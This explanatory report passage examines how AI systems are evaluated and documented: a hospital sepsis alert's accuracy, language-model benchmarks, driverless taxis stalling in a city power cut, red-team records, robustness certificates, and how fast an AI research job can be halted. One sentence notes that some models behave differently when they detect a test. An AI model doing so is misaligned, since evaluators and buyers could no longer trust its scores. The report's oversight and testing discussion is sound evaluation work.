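Singh added that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, since the two teams had defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic's figure could therefore be accurate under its own definitions but of little use to a hospital, because a sepsis alert doesn't help a doctor who has just ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis.

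In a statement quoted by Jercich, Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Epic said that a higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms, and that each health system has to find its own balance. It also cited earlier research in which the model had predicted sepsis accurately, and argued that in live use the alert would probably have identified the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

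Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, as Epic said, but the alert already missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and would then have missed more. Changing the threshold also doesn't change the AUC of 0.63. The 183 patients are a better argument for the alert, because earlier treatment might have saved some of their lives. But staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged stays for each of those patients, so whether the alert is justified depends on what else they could have done with that time.

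### The same alert in two hospitals

Even if a hospital knows the sensitivity and specificity of an alert exactly, it can't tell from them how many of its alerts will be correct. It also needs to know how common sepsis is among its patients. If *p* is the share of patients who develop sepsis, Bayes' rule gives

share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

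Suppose two hospitals each admit 10,000 patients and differ only in how many of those patients have sepsis. In both, the alert has the sensitivity (33%) and specificity (83%) it had in Michigan.

| | Sepsis in 2% of patients | Sepsis in 12% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 1,200 |
| Correct alerts | 66 | 396 |
| False alerts | 1,666 | 1,496 |
| All alerts | 1,732 | 1,892 |
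| Share of alerts that are correct | 4% | 21% |

Both hospitals could truthfully document the same sensitivity and specificity for the alert, and their staff would respond to a similar number of alerts. However, about one alert in five would be correct at the hospital where sepsis is common, compared with one in 26 at the hospital where it is rare. Nurses at the second hospital might reasonably start to ignore the alert.

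These two figures also change from one hospital to the next. Researchers from Michigan and two other universities tested the model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. This may be because sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick people.

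Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each of the nine hospitals. The AUC was 0.72 at the hospital with the least sepsis (4% of patients), but only 0.54 and 0.56 at the two where about 12% of patients had it. The model was barely better than chance at those two hospitals, where the higher rate of sepsis should, by Bayes' rule, have made its alerts most likely to be correct. Across 11 sites from three studies, the pooled AUC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), well below the range Epic had reported.

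### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so this time Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were fairly accurate. The new version also beat the old one at every site.

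To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Share with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Specificity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
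| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but alerts in Oregon were correct more often because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The thresholds also varied widely, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

The 60% sensitivity excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before staff had a blood count for them. The researchers left these patients out on Epic's advice. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model missed all of them, its sensitivity there was closer to 42%.

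Comparing the old AUC of 0.63 with the new 0.82 to 0.92 also does not measure the improvement, because the old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the 2026 data. Those data included people who came to the emergency department, many of whom are easy to rank because they are plainly not very ill. Including such patients can make a large difference to the AUC. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. Its AUC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted to hospital from the emergency department.

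Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition common in research, 0.94 under one based on the federal measure of hospital quality, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A hospital could thus raise its reported AUC from 0.89 to 0.94 by changing only the definition.

The way researchers count predictions changes the reported accuracy even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local retraining, at three hospitals in the Boston area. They first counted each hospital stay once, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, and 14.5% of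 alerts were correct. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts to 4%.

Counting by stay makes the model look more accurate, partly because it leaves out false alarms for sepsis patients long before they fell ill. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home quickly, which leaves less time for false alarms. Counting by the hour is closer to what a nurse experiences, although the results depend on the time window researchers choose. The gap was smaller in the four-site study. The AUC there was between 0.75 and 0.86 for predictions over the next four hours, but only 2% to 4% of those alerts were correct.

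The second version is clearly better, but many patients are still monitored with the first. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025 Epic counted 95 organisations using the second version and more than 100 using the first. The researchers did not design their study to test whether the second version reduces deaths, which is its main purpose.

### Which records would have exposed the problem

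NIST published its framework in 2023, after hospitals had adopted the first version of the sepsis alert. Its entries still give a fair idea of what a hospital's file might have contained. The table compares entries that a hospital could truthfully have written about a weak model with records that would have revealed the weakness.

| Subject | Truthful but uninformative | Informative |
|---|---|---|
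| Testing (2.5) | "The developer validated the model and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83." | The AUC on the hospital's own past patients, with a confidence interval |
| Construct validity (2.5) | "The developer identified sepsis from billing codes." | A comparison of the codes with doctors' reviews of patient charts, and results that use only scores from before treatment |
| Limits of generalisation (2.5) | "Performance may vary between hospitals." | The sepsis rate and mix of illnesses at the developer's sites, set beside the hospital's own |
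| Errors in the place of use (2.3) | "We chose a threshold within the recommended range." | Counts of caught cases, missed cases and false alerts at that threshold |

The warning that performance may vary is true of nearly every model, so readers learn nothing about this one from it. The entry on billing codes is more useful. Although it is a description and not a test result, an expert could have used it to spot the problem before anyone ran a test.

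Counts of the model's errors at the hospital using it would have been the most revealing record, and a hospital can collect them before any clinician sees an alert. Mass General Brigham did this with the second version, running it on patients for more than five months in 2024 and storing the predictions without showing them to staff. A small hospital may not have enough analysts to do the same, and might need to share the work with others or hire independent validators, as banks do for their financial models.

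It is debatable whether a hospital could have claimed to meet MEASURE 2.5 using only Epic's figures. NIST's wording refers to the system "to be deployed", which suggests evidence from the hospital's own setting, particularly if the hospital has retrained the model. But NIST does not specify whose patients the evidence must come from, so a compliance officer could easily file only the developer's results.

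According to NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on test, evaluation, verification and validation, the underlying difficulty is that developers know their model well but seldom know how customers will use it, while users know the setting but lack the developers' technical insight. The outline also treats results as valid only for a time, because both systems and their surroundings change.

NIST plans to turn the outline into a "zero draft", a detailed proposal that it will give to the private-sector committee representing the United States in international AI standards work. Like the framework, the draft will not prescribe methods, so a hospital will still have to decide how to define sepsis and count alerts. Progress has been slow. At the end of July 2026, NIST's project page listed only an outline for the testing standard, while a companion standard on public documentation had already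 reached a full draft.

### Benchmarks for language models

A hospital can eventually compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient. Language models are used for so many purposes that developers mostly report results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score can mislead a buyer in much the same ways as Epic's AUC.

Construct validity is often the weakest point. Suppose an ambulance service chooses a language model to summarise emergency calls because it has the best score on a benchmark called "medical reasoning". If the benchmark consists of multiple-choice exam questions, the score is good evidence that the model can answer such questions, but much weaker evidence that it will notice when a caller mentions chest pain in passing.

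*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a paper by researchers at MIT, Stanford and Cornell Tech, proposes that evaluators first state exactly what they want to claim. They should also decide whether the claim is about a criterion, such as accuracy on a defined task, or a construct, an abstract quality such as reasoning. A claim about a construct needs more support, because the evaluator has to justify inferring the quality from the model's answers. Many benchmarks seem to lack that support. According to the data-labelling company Kili Technology, a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks found widespread gaps in construct validity.

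Even the difficulty labels on individual questions can be doubtful. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) describes tests of 22 leading models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the writers misjudged the difficulty. In both cases, a buyer should be careful about treating a score as evidence of "expert level" ability.

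Leaked questions can also inflate benchmark scores. Developers train language models on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published with their answers. A model trained on those answers can score well by reproducing them, and its score then overstates how well it will do on new questions. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, grades models on data that only the programme holds, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. It will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Even with secret questions, scores can mislead because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

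A score also has a margin of error, and its size depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose an evaluator asks *n* questions *k* times each. Let *B* be the variance between questions in the model's chance of answering correctly, and *W* the average variance between its repeated answers to the same question. If the questions are a random sample of the wider population, the squared standard error of the score is

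- for benchmark accuracy: *W* / (*n* × *k*)
- for generalised accuracy: *B* / *n* + *W* / (*n* × *k*).

Asking each question more often shrinks the term with *W* but does not change *B* / *n*, because another set of questions might still have been harder. For example, a model that gets 80% on 200 questions, asked once each, has a 95% confidence interval for generalised accuracy of roughly 74% to 86%. Another model that scores 83% may be no better on new questions. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a supplier could truthfully advertise that its model beat a rival on a benchmark, even with little evidence that it would do better on other questions.

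Models can also have the same average score on two tasks but fail in different ways. A group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument was logically valid. Their errors on the table problems were more concentrated in particular questions, while on the logic questions they were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A buyer might avoid concentrated errors by finding out which questions cause them, but would need to check repeated answers to catch inconsistent ones.

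Guidance on all this is still new. In January 2026 NIST released a draft on automated benchmark tests, with sections on choosing benchmarks to suit an objective, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The accompanying notice, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and that benchmarks can't serve every purpose. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also covers automated tests but excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow it and still draw the wrong conclusion.

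Some evaluations come closer to the intended use by measuring uplift, the difference a system makes to what its users can do. On 24 November 2026, NIST asked for comments on a draft about such tests, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). For a sepsis alert, a similar test would compare how soon patients receive treatment, and how many survive, with and without the alert.

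## Resilience: driverless cars in a city power cut

Resilience is harder to test than routine performance because it concerns how a system behaves during rare events. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had named power outages among the conditions it tested for five years earlier, but its driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of junctions. Other cars had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025), and Waymo suspended its service.

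### Resilience, robustness and security

NIST treats robustness as part of validity. ISO/IEC TS 5723 describes a robust system as one that can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Resilience concerns how a system behaves when its performance does drop, and whether it recovers. NIST counts resilience as part of security, which also covers ways to prevent and deal with attacks.

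The ambulance service's call-ranking system is robust if it ranks calls as accurately on New Year's Eve, with shouting in the background, as on a quiet Tuesday. It is resilient if dispatchers can keep working safely when it crashes and it is soon running again. To be secure, it must also keep out anyone who wants to crash it. A system may have one of these properties without the others. For example, software that ranks calls accurately over bad phone lines may still take a day to restart.

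Treating resilience as part of security can lead a company to overlook failures that no attacker causes, such as a power cut. If it assigns MEASURE 2.7 to its security team, it may get extensive documentation on hackers and none on fires or floods.

### What the Playbook suggests measuring, and what it asks

NIST suggests useful measurements for both safety (MEASURE 2.6) and resilience (MEASURE 2.7). As elsewhere in the Playbook, the documentation questions are looser.

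| | Suggested measurements | Documentation questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 Safety | Downtime, incident response times, injuries, performance outside the normal range, and the range of conditions in which the system failed safely | What testing, "if any", has the organisation done? How far has it documented its methods and results? Can outsiders audit the system and report problems? |
| 2.7 Security and resilience | Downtime, incident response times, frequency of anomalies, and time-to-bypass (how long an attacker needs to get past a protection) | Does the plan cover system failure, among other risks? What has the organisation assessed, and what testing, "if any", has it done? How does it handle data? How will it make a third party's AI explainable? |

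None of the ten questions in the two entries is about how long the system takes to return to normal, so a company could answer them all without ever timing a recovery.

Even the suggested measurements only approximate resilience. Incident response time usually ends when staff start dealing with the problem. Downtime depends on what counts as "down", since a taxi fleet could be taking bookings while a hundred of its cars stand still.

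The suggested actions under MEASURE 2.6 are better. They include stress tests under high load, tests that recreate past incidents and near misses, and chaos engineering (deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest responds). A fleet operator that followed this advice would have had good reason to test how its cars respond to a large power cut.

### What Waymo had written about such conditions

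In its safety report, Waymo (2020) listed 47 skills that it tested. Number 44 was to detect and respond to "Unanticipated Lighting Conditions (e.g. power outages)". The list doesn't include test results, and the entry could refer to dark streets as easily as to dark traffic lights. Under the fallback described in the report, a car that cannot continue its trip should reach a "minimal risk condition", which may mean pulling over or simply coming to a safe stop. A companion paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), set the aim of handling "very challenging scenarios that we have reason to expect may occur" where the cars operate.

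The cars can also ask people for help. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that a car facing an odd arrangement of traffic cones, for example, may ask a remote agent which lane is closed. The agent looks at the camera feeds and answers the question or proposes a path, but the car's software still does the driving. In its *Advice Letter 0003* (2025), Waymo told its California regulator that it had designed this help to arrive "in a matter of seconds" and had developed its processes with natural disasters and other dangers in mind.

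At a dark traffic light, the software treats the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it requests confirmation from an agent that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. This is a sensible precaution for one car on an ordinary day, but these documents do not specify how many cars could request confirmation at once before answers no longer arrived within seconds.

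### What happened on 20 December

Waymo gave its account in a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its taxi service (Waymo 2026). The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA 2026). The table combines the two filings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic lights are already dark. For several hours Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them. |
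| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters have to move it. |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
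| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars. |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out. |

829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a stop from which a car cannot proceed without outside help. News reports and the county transport authority later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that is the number of stops, an average of about two per car.

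Waymo points out that the figure includes stops with other causes, such as congestion, and that it is hard to tell afterwards whether a car needed help. The figure therefore overstates how often cars stalled at dark traffic lights. But it leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes, and it counts a three-minute stop the same as a fifty-minute one.

The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city warns that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that its staff were too busy to record every incident.

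### Why help that takes seconds can take much longer

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, blamed a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these requests in its early days, when it had fewer cars, and the requests had worked during smaller outages.

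An example with invented figures shows how suddenly such a backlog can form. Suppose 20 agents are available and each check takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, most cars get an answer almost at once. If the number doubles to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait seven and a half minutes. The wait keeps rising for as long as requests arrive at that rate.

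A car at the back of the queue has to wait for a remote agent to become free, however fast its connection is. Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time, and that the median delay between a car and its American operations centres is about 150 milliseconds.

Bryant Walker Smith, who writes on the law of automated driving, suspected a problem of this kind before Waymo published its explanation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could compound delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also noticed that some stalled taxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone has to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

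Smith also criticises the idea of a minimal risk condition because it sets no minimum standard for what counts as a safe enough stop. A car that halts in a traffic lane at a dark junction has arguably reached a safe state for its passenger, but it may endanger a patient waiting for an ambulance stuck behind it. In NIST's terms, each car may have degraded safely while the fleet as a whole did not.

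### The changes, and the missing durations

Waymo told the regulator that it had set up internal alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologised and described better staffing for major incidents (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

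These changes address the right problem. Cars that send fewer queries need fewer agents, and an early alert gives managers time to take cars off the road before the queue grows too long. But the filing only describes the changes and includes no test in which several hundred cars, real or simulated, encountered dark traffic lights under the new arrangements.

The regulator had asked how long the stops lasted before anyone corrected them. At a conference on 9 January, Waymo would not give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Its January filing gave the number of stops and a timeline, but no durations. At the March hearing, Waymo again declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or how many remote operators it had for each car, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority.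 More detailed data go to the regulator, but the city cannot see them because Waymo claims they are confidential.

Waymo disclosed that more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That is good evidence that few cars needed towing, but the 96% would include a car that blocked a street for 40 minutes and then drove away. Most of the publicly known durations come from the people who were stuck. Besides the late ambulance, the city recorded a Waymo car holding up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes.

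The power cut was unusually large, and Waymo called it a "novel challenge", but the city describes an earlier warning. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company. NIST's advice to recreate past incidents and near misses would have applied to this emergency.

A 2024 California law requires operators of driverless cars, from July 2026, to have a telephone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Anyone can check this by timing a call, but a prompt answer won't necessarily get the car out of the way.

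### The safety record

One bad evening is weak evidence of how dangerous the cars are overall. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Through March 2026, over about 220 million miles without a human driver, it counted 47 fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, a 94% reduction, which implies about three such crashes instead of about 50. It also counted 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated. Waymo did this analysis itself, but the differences are too large to dismiss.

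These figures are strong evidence about safety on ordinary days but weak evidence about resilience, because crash statistics leave out a taxi that stops at a dark junction without hitting anyone and a patient who waits an extra 40 minutes for an ambulance. Still, a city deciding whether to allow the cars should weigh the delays against the serious injuries avoided, and the injuries may well matter more.

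Waymo's cars have got in the way of emergency crews on other occasions. KQED reported that, the day before the March hearing, one blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department said that firefighters can't always reach Waymo by phone, and that its remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car. Waymo's 2020 list of tested skills included responding to emergency vehicles and yielding to them at junctions.

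### What 300 successful trials can establish

Suppose Waymo had gone further than a list and published a result: 300 test crossings of dark junctions without a single stall. If each crossing has the same chance *p* of a stall, and the crossings are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is

(1 − *p*)^300.

The highest stall rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one at which the chance falls to 5%:

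(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

Even after 300 tests without a failure, the true rate could therefore be about 1%, which would mean about 70 stalls on a day with 7,000 crossings. When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is roughly −*p*, and that of 0.05 is roughly −3, so the limit after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. To show that stalls happen less than once in 10,000 crossings, the company would need about 30,000 successful trials.

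This formula can't use the 7,000 signals that the cars crossed, because that figure includes only successes. Waymo has not published how many attempts ended in a long wait.

The formula also assumes that stalls are independent, which isn't true when cars share a queue for remote help. Two hypothetical fleets each have an average stall rate of 1%. In fleet A, each crossing has an independent 1% chance of a stall. In fleet B, the remote help desk is overloaded on one day in a hundred, and every car stalls that day. With 800 cars each attempting one crossing a day, fleet A would have about eight stalls a day, while fleet B would have none for months and then 800 in one day. If engineers test each fleet with 300 crossings on a randomly chosen day, fleet A has a 5% chance of completing them all without a stall, and fleet B has a 99% chance. A perfect score is therefore good evidence against independent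 stalls but almost no evidence against a fleet-wide failure, which is much worse for the city.

Testing on 300 separate days would help, but it is slow, and the days might not include a power cut. It is better to create the overload on purpose, which simulation makes practical. In 2020 Waymo was already simulating around 20 million miles of driving a day. However many miles it covers, a simulation will reveal a queue only if it includes multiple cars and the people who answer the cars' requests for help.

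### Attackers and red-team records

Random trials are even less informative about attacks, because attackers choose their inputs. Suppose one camera image in a million makes the software misread a sign. The chance that 300 random images include one is about 0.03%, so the system will almost certainly pass. But an attacker can search for such an image, perhaps with a copy of the software, and then use it against every car in the fleet.

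NIST therefore suggests red-team exercises, in which people play the attacker. It advises organisations to document the range of conditions tested as well as the results, and to look for mismatches between claimed and actual performance. NIST's draft on attacks, released on 9 November 2026 and open for comments until 18 December, would provide useful headings for this record. It classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

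Without those details, a red-team result is hard to interpret. "The red team found no critical weaknesses" could describe six specialists who had the source code and three months, or two trainees who had one afternoon. Time-to-bypass also needs careful interpretation. If the team got past a filter in three hours, a team that good needs at most three hours. If it gave up after 40 hours, this team needed more than 40 with the access it had, but someone cleverer might need only ten minutes.

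### A mathematical guarantee

For some narrow questions, a proof can replace the search for bad inputs. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, the type of software that recognises objects in a camera image. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, empirical and formal ways to assess robustness. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove a property for every input in a defined region instead of testing a sample. For example, a proof might show that the network gives the same label to every image that differs from a given photograph by no more than an amount that the user of the standard must choose.

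Exact proofs become very slow for large networks. Randomised smoothing needs less computation, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) works out how much it guarantees. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel in each copy, labels the copies and returns the most common label. If nearly all the noisy copies get the same label, a small change to the original image cannot change the most common label.

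Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*A the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The top label cannot change as long as the image moves by less than the radius

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)].

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. In the worst case the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, so that *p*B = 1 − *p*A, and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*A). With noise of 0.5 and a top-label probability of 0.99,

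R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

An attacker who moves the image by a distance *d* cannot lower the top label's probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *d*/σ). This bound is still 63% at a distance of 1, and it reaches 50%, where the majority could change, at 1.16.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate *p*A, using the same calculation as for the 300 crossings. If 300 noisy copies all get the same label, *p*A is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. The trials are independent here because the evaluator draws the noise. The guarantee holds for every image within the radius, including any that an attacker has carefully designed.

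The radius is small, though. A typical test image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in all, on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening the whole image by one of the 256 usual levels moves it a distance of about 1.5, and turning a single pixel from black to white moves it about 1.7. Both changes fall outside the guarantee, although the software may well still label the images correctly. The guarantee also does not cover a sticker on a road sign or fog on the lens.

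The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same. If the software mistakes a stop sign for a billboard, the proof may guarantee that wrong label. Researchers therefore count only images whose label is both correct and guaranteed. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues achieved this for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised the figure to 71% by removing the noise before labelling, but that is still far too low for a car to rely on.

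Waymo says its cars can confidently recognise dark traffic lights in most contexts. The problem on 20 December was the wait for confirmation, which no proof about camera images limits. A robustness certificate filed under MEASURE 2.7 could therefore be correct and still have no bearing on whether the fleet recovers from a power cut.

### A record that would support a claim of resilience

A reader needs five things from the record to judge whether a fleet recovers. The last column shows how much of this Waymo and the city have made public about 20 December.

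| Entry | What it should contain | Public information on 20 December |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | What failed, how suddenly and over what area | A power cut across nearly a third of the city |
| Load | Cars in the area, requests per minute and agents on duty | 829 cars over 11 hours, with no count of requests or agents |
| Degraded state | What the cars did when they could not drive normally, and whom they obstructed | Cars waited at junctions and in traffic lanes, and blocked fire crews, an ambulance and public transport |
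| Recovery time | The median and longest wait for a car, and the time until the whole service was normal | Service resumed the next day, with no durations for the stops |
| Who ran the test | The testers, their independence from the developers and their access to the data | No test, only accounts of a real event from the company and the city |

An entry that met this standard might read, with invented figures: "On 12 May we simulated 800 cars meeting 60 dark junctions within ten minutes, with 20 agents on duty. Cars left the traffic lane within 30 seconds in 97% of cases. The median wait for an answer was 40 seconds and the longest was six minutes. Requests returned to their usual level after 25 minutes. The city's emergency department chose the junctions and kept a copy of the logs." A reader could object to the six-minute wait or ask about the other 3% of cases. Listing "power outages"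 among tested skills doesn't give readers enough detail to do either.

San Francisco has asked regulators to require something similar. It wants operators to write emergency plans, consult the city on them, share the number, length and location of stops, and join in exercises. Some of these would be tabletop exercises, in which officials and company staff talk through an imagined disaster. Tabletop exercises cost little and are good at revealing problems such as incorrect phone numbers, but they provide no evidence of recovery time because no cars move and no queues form. The city therefore also wants the option of exercises on the road.

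The city also wants the requirements to grow with the fleet. The queue calculation shows that a test result for 800 cars and 20 agents does not apply to 1,600 cars and the same 20 agents, so the operator would have to repeat the test whenever it added many cars or reduced its remote staff.

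## Controllability: a stated time to halt an AI system

Controllability is the power to intervene in a running system. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo could suspend its taxi service but could not quickly clear the cars that were already blocking streets. Companies sometimes express controllability as a time. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it could halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order. A figure like this is easier to check than most claims in a risk file, but it covers only the last stage of an intervention. Someone first has to notice the problem and decide to act, and experiments suggest that people often fail to notice.

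### Where the standards place controllability

Parts of controllability appear throughout NIST's framework, although it is not one of the framework's seven characteristics. Quoted words in the table are NIST's.

| Place in the framework | Wording | Evidence implied |
|---|---|---|
| Account of safety | Practical approaches include "the ability to shut down, modify, or have human intervention". | A working means of stopping or changing the system |
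| MAP 3.5 | Processes for human oversight "are defined, assessed, and documented". | A description of who oversees what, and an assessment of the process |
| MEASURE 2.6 | Safety metrics reflect "response times for AI system failures". | Measured times |
| MEASURE 2.8 | Transparency and accountability risks "are examined and documented". | The Playbook suggests statistics on how often people override the system |
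| MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms are "in place and applied" to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that departs from its intended use. | A mechanism that works, and staff who know that they are responsible for it |
| MANAGE 4.1 | Monitoring plans include "appeal and override". | A route by which people can contest and change an output |

MANAGE 2.4 has the strongest wording. To meet it, an organisation must have a mechanism for switching the system off and staff who understand their responsibilities, so a policy that nobody has put into practice is not enough. But NIST sets no time limit and does not mention testing the mechanism. Under MAP 3.5, the organisation documents its oversight in accordance with its own policies, so a company that adopted MAP 3.5 without MANAGE 2.4 could have a well-documented oversight process but no way to switch the system off.

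The international standards treat controllability as a distinct property. The definition in ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 AI vocabulary, depends on whether control is possible, so a system with a working off switch is controllable even if nobody is ready to use it.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, breaks controllability into parts that engineers can test. One part is the ability of whoever controls the system to observe its state, such as running or paused, and change it. Another is the transfer of control between the system and a person, including the steps, the cost and how to handle uncertainty during the transfer. The specification also covers ways to verify and validate these functions.

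The ambulance service could test the two parts separately. An engineer can test the change of state by pausing the call-ranking system and checking that no new rankings appear. Testing the transfer of control also requires dispatchers. If 40 calls are waiting when the system pauses, the dispatchers have to work out which ones it has already ranked before they can rank the rest by hand. The pause might take one second and the handover six minutes, so a log of the pause would be poor evidence about the handover.

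Article 14 of the EU AI Act adds that providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They need a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a "halt in a safe state". A driverless taxi stopped on a railway crossing, for example, would not be in a safe state.

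Article 14 sets no maximum time for the halt and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and works, but needs much longer to find out whether the person in charge of it would know when to press it.

### What the 35 seconds cover

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes how the company handles its most capable models from training to release. A separate announcement, *Control Room*, covers the halting system of the same name. OpenAI says the system tracks research jobs and stops a model's output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene".

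The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) attributes the delay to how OpenAI's infrastructure checks whether a job has permission to run the model. The infrastructure stores the result for a short time instead of checking at every step, so a job can continue for a while after staff withdraw its permission. OpenAI is working to reduce this delay to zero.

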